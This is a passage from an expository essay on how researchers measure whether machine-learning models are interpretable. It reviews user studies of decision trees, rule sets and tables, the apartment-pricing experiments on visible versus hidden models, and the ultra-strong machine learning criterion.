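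The thesis gives a new definition, under which a model is interpretable if users with a certain level of expertise can understand it "through its representation" within a given time limit. Bibal suggests describing each situation on five scales: the user's expertise, the time available, the easiness of the task, the readability of the representation, and the readability of the data. A tree ten levels deep may count as interpretable for someone with an afternoon to study it but not for someone with a minute.

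This is closer to a grey scale, but Bibal doesn't use it for measurement. He says that his thesis, like most of the literature, considers how interpretable a model is in itself, because this allows an objective analysis. As support, he says many people would agree that decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. This again ranks models by type, which he and Frénay had questioned in 2016.

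Bibal moved further from the survey on what the law requires. He and Frénay had written that some countries require clear reasons for refusing credit, and inferred that the model behind the refusal must be interpretable. Bibal later studied such laws with legal researchers and found four levels of requirement for businesses. A company may have to disclose the main features a model uses, all of its features, how it combines them, or the whole model. European consumer law, for example, requires companies that rank offers to disclose only the main parameters and their relative importance. Only the fourth level essentially requires an interpretable model. For the others, a bank could use a black box and explain its decisions with a separate tool.

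User studies were still uncommon in 2020. Bibal, Frénay and Bruno Dumas had published guidelines in 2019 for machine-learning researchers who wanted to run one. They advised researchers to first work out what real task the model is for, who will use it, and what to measure, such as accuracy, response time or the users' own ratings.

The survey's main proposal was to turn people's judgements into a formula, and Bibal came closest to this in his work on data visualisation. He studied dimensionality reduction, which compresses data with many features into a few dimensions, in this case the two of a scatter plot. In one experiment, 54 people who knew machine learning saw eight plots of the same dataset at a time. They had 15 hearts to share among the eight, and could reject a plot or give it one to four hearts. This produced a large set of preferences between pairs of plots.

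Bibal and his colleagues then looked for a combination of existing quality measures that would reproduce these preferences. Each plot *i* gets a score

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1,i</sub> + … + *w*<sub>q</sub>*m*<sub>q,i</sub>,

where the *m*'s are the plot's values on *q* measures and the *w*'s are weights. The probability that people prefer plot *i* to plot *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

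When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards one as plot *i*'s score increases relative to the other's. The algorithm finds the weights that best fit people's choices. A program can then score a new plot without asking anyone, which user studies alone can't do.

The formula predicted 62.3 percent of the preferences correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A more flexible method based on many decision trees reached 70 percent. The useful measures included how scattered the points were, how clearly the plot separated groups, and how well it preserved the original data's structure. In an earlier study, a measure of structure preservation agreed with people's choices 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for the best measure of group separation and 76.4 percent for a combination of measures.

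The same method could work for classifiers. Researchers would collect people's choices between pairs of models and fit weights to measures such as the number of leaves and the number of features. But these participants compared scatter plots and chose the ones they liked, which may not be the ones they understood best. To find out whether smaller trees are easier to understand, researchers have to test how well people understand trees of different sizes.

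## Experiments on whether smaller models are easier to understand

In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". Jean Hayes Michie's comparison of rules about trains had come close, but it was unpublished. Pazzani added that nobody had shown that size is the only thing that matters, either. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) quotes his remark and borrows an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe to show that a short description can be hard to follow. One could compress some driving directions into a very short instruction to take every left turn that doesn't lead onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president, but few drivers could follow it.

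A few researchers had already begun testing their heuristics on users when Bibal and Frénay called for such tests. These researchers measured different things, from correct answers to plausibility, and the measures don't always lead to the same conclusion.

### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans and colleagues published one of the first of these experiments, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They compared three ways of writing down a classifier, of which the decision table is the least familiar. The bank's tree would look like this as a decision table:

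| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Debts above 40% of income? | – | No | Yes |
| **Prediction** | repays | repays | defaults |

A dash means that the answer doesn't matter. The table is "single-hit", which means that every applicant fits exactly one column.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues on business students who had never used any of the model formats tested. The students had to classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues recorded their accuracy, answer times and confidence. The students did best with single-hit tables. In every format, larger models tended to make them slower, less accurate and less confident.

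Pazzani had noted that this result was missing. Huysmans and colleagues also suggested that beyond some level of complexity a model stops being useful in practice, though they noted that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the experiment. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't report whether the students knew anything about the subject of the models. If they didn't, the larger models may have given them more trouble than they would give an expert.

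In *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of Rule-Based Machine Learning Models*, Kliegr (2017) points out that a 2013 paper by Fernando Otero and Alex Freitas misreports this result as the opposite, that larger models were more comprehensible. Kliegr quotes the original sentence, which rules out that reading.

The advantage of tables also limits what can be learned from counting a model's parts. A table and a tree can represent the same function, so if people do better with the table, the difference must come from the format. Kliegr describes a similar finding from 2016 by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose participants understood sets of rules better than lists of rules. A list of ten rules can be harder to understand than a set of ten because the tenth rule in a list applies only if the previous nine did not, so a reader has to keep those nine in mind, while each rule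 in a set can be read by itself.

### Asking people which model they understand

Also in 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson showed students pairs of models and asked which model in each pair was more understandable. Three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms produced the models from two small public datasets, one about employment contracts and one about prescribing contact lenses. Piltaver and colleagues report that 50 students took part, while Fürnkranz and colleagues report 100.

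The students generally found trees more understandable than rules. They preferred the smaller models for contact lenses but the larger ones for employment contracts. Allahyari and Lavesson thought familiarity explained the difference. Many students had probably never seen the medical terms in the contact lens data, so each extra condition made a model harder to understand. They knew more about jobs, so the larger models may have helped them by giving more steps and attributes for each decision.

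This is a reasonable guess, but two datasets can't confirm it, because they differ in many ways besides familiarity. The models also came from different algorithms, so a larger model differed from a smaller one in content as well as size. The students gave only their opinions, and as Rüping warned, people may call a model clear because it agrees with what they already believe. A longer model of employment contracts has more room for things a student would expect to see.

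### What slows a reader down

Piltaver and colleagues designed their experiment to separate a tree's size from its other properties. They used a single dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, because everyone knows enough about animals to follow a tree that classifies them. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and 2 to 4 branches at each test. The participants were researchers and students in Slovenia and Croatia, nearly all with a background in computing. Sixty-nine of them did the first task, and 52 finished all 98 questions.

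Four of the tasks had right answers:

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which properties would have to change for the tree to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find a property that is unusual for a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The task in the top row is forward simulation, and the task in the second row is close to counterfactual simulation. The times aren't fully comparable because the second task needed more mouse clicks.

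Each person answered questions about many trees, so Piltaver and colleagues could compare each person's performance across trees. They looked at pairs of questions in which one property increased by a step and the others stayed the same. The most important property was the depth of the question, which earlier experiments had ignored. This is the number of tests between the top of the tree and the deepest leaf that a reader needs for the answer. In the bank's tree, a question about an applicant who missed no payments has a depth of one, and this would not change if the bank added fifty leaves on the other side.

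In the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them significantly harder in 16 of 18. More leaves also slowed people down, but only on nontrivial questions, and the effect was generally weaker than that of depth. The difference between the two effects was smaller in the last two tasks, where people had to look at more of the tree.

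Neither property had much effect on whether people got the answer right. This differs from the experiment with business students, who made more mistakes with larger models. One likely reason is that people with computing degrees make few mistakes on trees with at most 11 leaves. Experience did matter on the hardest task, where data-mining experts were right 89 percent of the time and students 64 percent.

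Size looks much better as a measure of what people think of a tree. Participants rated 11 trees on a five-point scale, and the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the number of nodes and only 0.57 for the depth of the tree.

The wording of the scale may partly explain this. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), a pilot study with 18 people, prints the scale in full. To call a tree "very easy to comprehend", participants had to agree that they could easily remember it and explain it to someone else without looking at the figure. This is close to Feng and Michie's "evaluable in the head", but it makes low ratings almost inevitable for large trees, since there is more to remember. In the pilot, the number of leaves also predicted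 people's ratings (a correlation of 0.95) better than the time they needed for a correct answer (0.42 to 0.66, depending on the task).

Piltaver and colleagues also tested factors other than leaf count. They showed people two trees side by side and asked them to rate their preference from −3 to 3, with 0 meaning no difference. People preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. But they also preferred a graphical tree to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names to labels such as "Attribute 12" by 1.54. In the statement-checking task, a negated statement slowed people down more than extra leaves or depth did. So Pazzani was right to doubt that size is the only factor.

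One of the pairs happens to test the advice that trees should be linear as well as small. Both trees had nine leaves and four three-way tests. In one tree the tests formed a single chain, which Feng and Michie call fully linear. In the other, the first test led directly to the other three. The average preference was 0.15. About a third of the participants saw no difference, and those with more than a slight preference split roughly evenly. These were opinions about only one pair of trees, but they don't support the advice to make trees linear.

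### Counting the tests a reader needs

Because the depth of the question mattered so much, Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that takes it into account:

*c* = Σ<sub>l</sub> *w*<sub>l</sub> *d*<sub>l</sub>,

where *d*<sub>l</sub> is the depth of leaf *l* and *w*<sub>l</sub> is a weight that the user picks. If the weight is the share of cases that end in that leaf, *c* is the average number of tests a case needs.

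Suppose 90 percent of the bank's applicants missed no payments. These applicants need one test in the small tree and the others need two, so *c* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If the bank replaces the debt test with a large subtree, so that the other applicants need seven tests on average, the tree may have dozens of leaves, but *c* rises only to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. A loan officer who handles one application at a time would hardly notice the change on most days. In 2013, Otero and Freitas proposed a similar measure for rule lists, which counts the conditions a person has to check to get a prediction.

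With equal weights, this measure correlated with people's ratings at 0.74, well below the 0.97 for the number of leaves. That isn't surprising, because the participants were rating whole trees. A second measure, which adds up the number of branches at each test on the way to a leaf, reached 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by the share of cases. Piltaver and colleagues didn't report how well either measure predicts speed.

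### Short and long rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues instead tested only how plausible models are, not how comprehensible. They call one model more plausible than another if people are more likely to accept it, and more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.

Fürnkranz and colleagues recruited paid online workers in English-speaking countries. Each worker saw two rules that made the same kind of prediction and said which was more plausible, and how strongly they preferred it. For example, one rule predicted that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the other predicted that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The researchers chose subjects on which people could understand the rules but would rarely know if they were true, and paired rules that covered similar numbers of cases.

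| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation between length and plausibility (*τ*) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

The correlation here is Kendall's *τ*, which compares judgements two at a time. Leaving ties aside,

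*τ* = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* counts the comparisons in which greater length goes with greater plausibility and *D* counts those in which it goes with less. A *τ* of 0.37 means that a little over two thirds of the comparisons favour length. The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if length made no difference.

Workers therefore preferred longer rules on two subjects and had no clear preference on the other two. The mushroom result is the strongest but also the most fragile, because it rests on only ten pairs. Asking 25 people about each pair makes the *p*-value small, but it doesn't make the ten pairs more typical of rules in general. If a few of the longer rules happened to mention convincing properties, those rules could account for much of the correlation.

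Even if the preference is real, it doesn't contradict Huysmans and colleagues, because the workers never had to apply the rules. The rule about anise is still faster to apply than the rule with four conditions, and it leaves fewer chances for error.

### Why a longer rule can seem more convincing

Doctors had objected to short models years before this experiment. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite Igor Kononenko, who reported in 1993 that medical experts found the rules from a decision tree too short. They preferred another kind of model, whose explanations listed every attribute with a weight for or against the diagnosis. Kliegr cites a similar report by Nada Lavrač from 1998, in which physicians disliked heavily pruned trees because the trees described patients too poorly to support a reliable decision.

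One explanation is that a short rule may identify something without describing it. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" works in a zoo, but somebody who knew only this rule would not know that elephants are large, grey and heavy. Ryszard Michalski, who co-wrote the soybean study, called such rules discriminative and contrasted them with characteristic rules, which list everything members of a class have in common. A doctor may want a characteristic rule to compare the whole description with the patient. Dragan Gamberger and Lavrač tried a compromise in 2003. They kept the learned rules unchanged but listed other attributes that differed between the sick and the healthy, and medical experts found the rules more plausible as a result.

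Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two rule lists for identifying poisonous mushrooms. An ordinary algorithm produced a list with 11 rules and 13 conditions. Its first rule says that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous. An algorithm that favours characteristic rules produced a list with 7 rules and 35 conditions. Its first rule requires a white veil, close gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk. Both lists cover the same 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first list has fewer conditions and the second has fewer rules, so researchers who rely on size would have to choose which to count. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rules more convincing. Not everyone will agree, since a foul smell is a more obvious warning than a white veil.

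Another possible explanation is that people misjudge probabilities. In a famous experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, participants read a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like a feminist. Most of them, 85 percent, thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

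*P*(feminist and bank teller) ≤ *P*(bank teller).

The extra detail made the description fit Linda better, and people mistook the better fit for a higher probability. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

The comparison with rules is imperfect, though. A rule's confidence is the share of the cases it covers that it predicts correctly, and adding a condition can raise it. Suppose 40 of 100 borrowers who missed a payment defaulted, including 24 of the 30 who also had high debts. A rule that predicts default from a missed payment alone has a confidence of 0.4, and adding high debts as a condition raises it to 0.8. Preferring the longer rule here is not a mistake. The workers in the first mushroom experiment saw no confidence figures, and guessing that the more specific rule has fewer exceptions is sensible. This guess misled them only in that the paired rules often had similar confidence.

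A simpler possibility is that people misread "and". "She invited friends and colleagues" usually means that she invited people from either group, not just people who were both. A worker who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when extra conditions can only narrow it. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with workers who first had to answer questions that required the logical meaning of "and". For mushrooms, the correlation between length and plausibility fell from 0.37 to 0.28 but remained significant. For cities, it was no longer significant, but those results varied so much that this is weak evidence. Misreading "and" may explain some of the preference for longer rules, but apparently not all of it.

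Kliegr's thesis, which reports an earlier analysis of these experiments, examines twenty cognitive biases that could affect how people read rules. He found the clearest evidence for insensitivity to sample size, or paying too little attention to how many cases a figure is based on. A rule that was right for 9 of 10 borrowers has the same confidence as one that was right for 900 of 1,000, but the second figure is far more reliable. Adding conditions to a rule usually reduces the number of cases it covers, so a reader who ignores sample size will overlook the main statistical weakness of long rules. Kliegr found limited evidence for a few other biases, including the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

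Although Kliegr found that people like long rules, he recommends making models shorter because a shorter model creates fewer opportunities for bias. He also built an algorithm that trims rules after training. On 22 datasets, it removed an average of 53 percent of the conditions without changing accuracy. But he didn't test whether people judge the trimmed rules better.

Fürnkranz and colleagues, by contrast, count plausibility as one aspect of interpretability. That is hard to accept if the aim is to measure understanding. The bank could add to its rule for defaults the condition that the applicant is over 18, which is true of everyone who can apply. The predictions would stay the same and readers would learn nothing about the model, but some might find the rule more convincing. But a doctor who rejects a three-leaf tree as implausible won't use it, however easy it is to follow, so the bank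 or hospital has reason to measure plausibility separately.

A rule's plausibility also depends on whether its conditions point in the direction people expect. Pazzani and colleagues showed neurologists rules for diagnosing dementia. The neurologists were less willing to accept rules that counted a symptom as evidence against the disease, even though such rules can be the same length as ones they would accept.

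### When size is a usable measure

The evidence that decision trees with fewer leaves are easier to understand is strongest for small trees that use the same familiar attributes and the same layout. If the bank has to choose between such a tree with 4 leaves and one with 10, it can expect people to find the smaller one easier to understand as a whole. That matters most to readers like the regulator, who need to understand all of it. For a loan officer assessing one application, the number of tests that application goes through is a better guide to how easy the tree is to follow.

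These results are not good evidence about much larger trees, since Piltaver and colleagues tested none with more than 11 leaves and advise caution beyond that. The experiments can't settle whether a regulator would find 60 leaves as unmanageable as 1,000, or could cope with 60 if the bank divided them into named parts, as Shapiro did with his chess trees.

Size is a poor measure for comparing a table with a tree or a list with a set, because the format itself changes how well people do. It is also a poor guide to which models people will accept, especially if they know the subject, and doctors have found larger models more acceptable than smaller ones. An algorithm that minimises the number of leaves will tend to produce trees that people can read quickly, but the bank would still have to find out whether its loan officers make better decisions with them.

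## An experiment on whether a visible, simple model improves decisions

A loan officer may easily follow a small tree and still make poor decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues directly studied the decisions people make with models, in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

The researchers treat interpretability as a latent property, meaning one that nobody can adjust or measure directly and that has to be inferred from its effects. They write that it "must be defined by people's behavior". An experiment can change something that may influence interpretability, such as the number of features or whether people see the model's workings, and then measure what people do. The researchers measured how well people predict the model's output, how closely people follow the model when that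 would help them, and whether people correct it when it is badly wrong.

### One set of predictions, four presentations

The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, its monthly fee and its distance from the subway. Most people also had the help of a model. One version of the model used only two of the facts:

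price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For a one-bathroom, 925-square-foot apartment, the formula gives a price of $1,015,000. The other version of the model used all eight facts. Some people saw the numbers in the formula, while others saw only which facts the model used and its predicted price.

The researchers gave both versions the same weights for bathrooms and floor area. With one exception, they chose apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. People in different groups saw the same apartments and almost always the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

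The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were trick cases. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, the model valued this cramped apartment at $1.5 million.

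The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to be best at predicting the output of the visible two-feature model, and to follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They did not register a prediction about which group would do better on the traps, but they admit they expected it to be people who saw the model's workings.

### Predicting the model and following it

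If *m* is the model's prediction, *u*<sub>m</sub> a person's guess at that prediction and *u*<sub>a</sub> the person's own estimate of the price, then

simulation error = |*m* − *u*<sub>m</sub>| and deviation = |*m* − *u*<sub>a</sub>|.

The first hypothesis was right. People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error (*p* < 0.001), and the gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights, although they had enough information to calculate the prediction exactly.

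The second hypothesis failed. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy it. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature version (*p* = 0.5). The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. The presentation also made little difference to the accuracy of people's own estimates. The largest gap among the four groups that had a model was about $16,000, or 1 percent of the average price, and all four were more accurate than the people who had none.

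A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured following in another way. Participants first estimated every price without a model (*u*<sub>1</sub>), then saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate (*u*<sub>2</sub>). The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>| / |*m* − *u*<sub>1</sub>|.

If someone first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes their estimate to $1.2 million, they have moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model.

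That comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the workings, so their effects could cancel out. The preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also reports statistics for each factor separately. These imply that people followed a visible model slightly less closely than a hidden one in the first experiment (*p* = 0.016), but gave a visible model more weight in the third (*p* = 0.001). So visibility may affect how closely people follow a model, but not in a consistent direction.

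### Missing a large mistake

On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's workings gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (*p* = 0.003). Those who saw the two-feature formula stayed closest. Their estimates averaged $1.48 million, so as a group they barely corrected the model.

A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case the cost of living in Manhattan had confused participants from elsewhere. The result was the same (*p* < 0.001), but the effect was small in both experiments. The variances in the preprint imply that showing the model's workings moved people's estimates closer to its predictions by about $37,000 in the first experiment (2.5 percent of the predicted price) and about $6,700 in the second (4.5 percent).

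The apartment with two bathrooms was real and sold for $649,000, while the two-feature model predicted about $1.2 million. People shown any of the four presentations of the model estimated the price less accurately than people with no model, and those who could see the model's workings were the least accurate. But for this apartment, seeing the workings did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, perhaps because two bathrooms are not unusual enough to produce a difference.

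In the third experiment the disadvantage of visible models disappeared for both apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had to explain why.

### Too much information?

One of the two causes they suggest is information overload. With a formula on the screen, people have more to look at and may not notice that an apartment is odd. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment before they saw the model, so they had a better chance of noticing the extra bathrooms.

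The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so the price they saw was far too high. Those with a hidden model saw a lower number, because they had wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead.

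A fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people. It used only the two-feature model, and participants no longer guessed the model's prediction first, which removed that anchor. The two odd apartments were the one from before and an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Above each of these, half the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

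Without the warning, people who saw the formula once again corrected the model less than people who didn't (*p* < 0.001 for both apartments). When the warning was shown, people corrected the model more, and the amount of correction no longer differed significantly between the visible and hidden versions.

This fits the overload explanation but doesn't establish it. The warning told people what was wrong and asked them to take it into account, which would help regardless of why they had missed it. For example, a formula that adds $350,000 per bathroom may give people a reason to accept a high price, and the warning may weaken that reason. Overload also doesn't easily explain the first experiment, where people who saw two weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who saw eight. Anchoring could explain that result, but not the result of the fourth experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh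 and colleagues didn't record where people looked or ask them to reason aloud, and they acknowledge they can't say much about what people were thinking.

### One quantity or several

In the first experiment, the visible two-feature model came first of the four presentations on prediction and last on correcting the three-bathroom price. If interpretability were a single quantity, and more of it made people better both at predicting a model and at catching its mistakes, the same presentation would have come first on both tests. The two tests therefore can't be measuring the same thing. Calling interpretability a latent property suggests that one hidden quantity lies behind the various measures, and in that case they should rise and fall together, which these don't.

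One could make "interpretability" name a single quantity by using it only for simulatability and treating the correction of mistakes as a benefit that may or may not follow. A good argument for this is that people didn't need to understand the model to correct it. Those with hidden models may have done better partly because they misunderstood the model and anchored on their own wrong guesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that someone who moves away from a bad prediction need not know why it is bad. But under this narrower definition, a bank could prove its model interpretable without showing that its loan officers will notice when the model goes wrong, which may be what the regulator cares about.

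Testing only whether people correct a model's mistakes can also mislead. A person who cut a fifth off every price the model gave would look vigilant on the two traps but do badly on many ordinary apartments. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both whether people catch an AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

Other evidence suggests that a single number is not enough to measure interpretability. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) included people in the search for a model and used their performance, rather than a heuristic measure, to decide which candidates counted as interpretable. The results tended to favour different heuristics on different datasets.

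### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues got much more uniform results in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They used sets of rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule in the technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recommends dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact would change whether it was right.

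The researchers varied the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts it introduced, and how often the relevant terms recurred. A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. These are the average times that each addition cost people who answered correctly:

| Addition | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
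| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 1.9 s (not significant) | 0.9 s (not significant) |

Adding a new concept therefore slowed people down as much as adding five or six rules. None of these additions significantly affected accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

People also took 13 seconds longer for medicines and 8 seconds longer for food when a concept was named and defined separately than when its conditions were written out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and the result seems to conflict with Shapiro's chess trees, which became readable once a chess master had named their parts. But the chess master already knew the concepts, while the aliens' concepts were new to everybody. Each name also appeared only twice in the rules, so people had little chance to make up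 the time they spent learning it.

The order of these effects was much the same for all three tasks, and people's ratings of difficulty mostly agreed with their response times. This consistency looks like evidence of the single quantity that the apartment experiments failed to find. However, all three tasks require people to work out from the rules what the model recommends, without judging whether the recommendation is good. Lage and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their tasks to finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model, which is where the measures in the apartment experiments stopped agreeing.

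### Lay people and low stakes

One objection to the apartment experiments is that the participants were amateurs with little reason to care. They received between $1 and $2.50, regardless of how well they did, and used the model for one short session. A property valuer who had worked with the formula for a year would probably know that it overvalues bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts, other models or other subjects could give different results.

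The researchers were themselves experts who benefited from a visible model. They designed the traps by reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued extra bathrooms. With a hidden model, they would have had to find this weakness by trial and error. An auditor with time to look for a model's faults in advance may therefore gain a great deal from seeing how it works, even if a clerk processing one case after another does not.

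The reply limits how far the results apply, but it doesn't show that interpretability is a single quantity. If showing the formula helps an auditor find errors but makes a clerk miss them, then how interpretable the model is still depends on the person and the task. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will use a visible model well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them.

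The evidence on whether stakes affect the results is thin. Lage and colleagues compared a medical setting, where a mistake could be fatal, with a food setting, where it would only be unpleasant. They found the same trends in both, but no real patient depended on the answers. They also excluded more than half of their 900 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results come from people who are fairly good at logic puzzles.

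### Explanations from language models

Similar problems arise when people use large language models, which usually give reasons for their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

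Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

The apartment formula is the model itself, while Theta's explanations are arguments for an answer and may not describe how a language model reached it. So both a faithful account of how a model works and a mere argument for its answer can lead people to accept a mistake. In each study, it helped to draw people's attention to the case itself, with a warning about the bathrooms in one and a source they could check in the other.

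People can also trust AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had been right at first. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10 percent of the time. The features of an explanation that made people trust it also differed from those that predicted whether the AI was right.

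## Experiments in which people learn from what a program learned

The participants in the apartment experiments could see the model's prediction when they gave their estimates. Michie had proposed a different kind of test in 1988, which concerns what people can do after they have studied a program's results. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate it as the last of three criteria for machine learning:

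- A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also states its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches a hypothesis to people, who then do better than people who have studied only the training data.

A neural network that predicts defaults better as the bank adds records meets only the weak criterion. GOSDT also meets the strong criterion, because it produces a tree. Quinlan's program meets the strong criterion too, even though a chess master couldn't follow its tree of 177 nodes. For the program to meet the ultra-strong criterion, people would have had to become better at judging positions by studying the tree.

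### From mental fit to a difference in scores

The bank could test its tree on trainee loan officers. One group studies 30 past loans, and another studies the tree that the algorithm learned from those loans. Both groups then predict the outcomes of new loans without these materials. If the first group is right 65 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, studying the tree instead of the loans raises accuracy by 15 percentage points.

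Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call this difference the explanatory effect:

*E*<sub>ex</sub>(*D*, *H*, *M*(*E*)) = *C*<sub>ex</sub>(*D*, *H*, *M*(*E*)) − *C*(*D*, *H*, *E*).

Here *D* is the correct definition of the concept, *H* is a group of people, *E* is a set of examples, and *M*(*E*) is the theory that the algorithm *M* learned from them. *C*<sub>ex</sub> is people's average accuracy on new cases after briefly studying an explanation based on the theory, and *C* is their accuracy after studying only the examples. The theory is beneficial to the group if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

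Muggleton and colleagues also define the comprehensibility of a program by itself, as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and "without further sight" of it. They modelled this on school reading tests for children. The definition makes Feng and Michie's "evaluable in the head" a condition of the test, and it requires the researcher to specify who takes the test.

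However, the explanatory effect depends on whether the theory is right as well as on mental fit. Officers who perfectly learn an inaccurate tree will repeat its mistakes, and might do worse than officers who saw only the examples. Muggleton and colleagues accept that people will benefit only when the machine learning is effective.

### Family trees and imaginary chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues tested programs from inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logical rules about how things are related. This is one of them, translated from the programming language Prolog:

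```
X is the p of Y   if X is the p1 of some Z, and Z is the p1 of Y
X is the p1 of Y  if X is the father of Y
X is the p1 of Y  if X is the mother of Y
```

The last two lines define *p1* as "father or mother", so *p1* means "parent" and *p* means "grandparent". Someone who knows that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother can work out that *p* holds between John and Harry.

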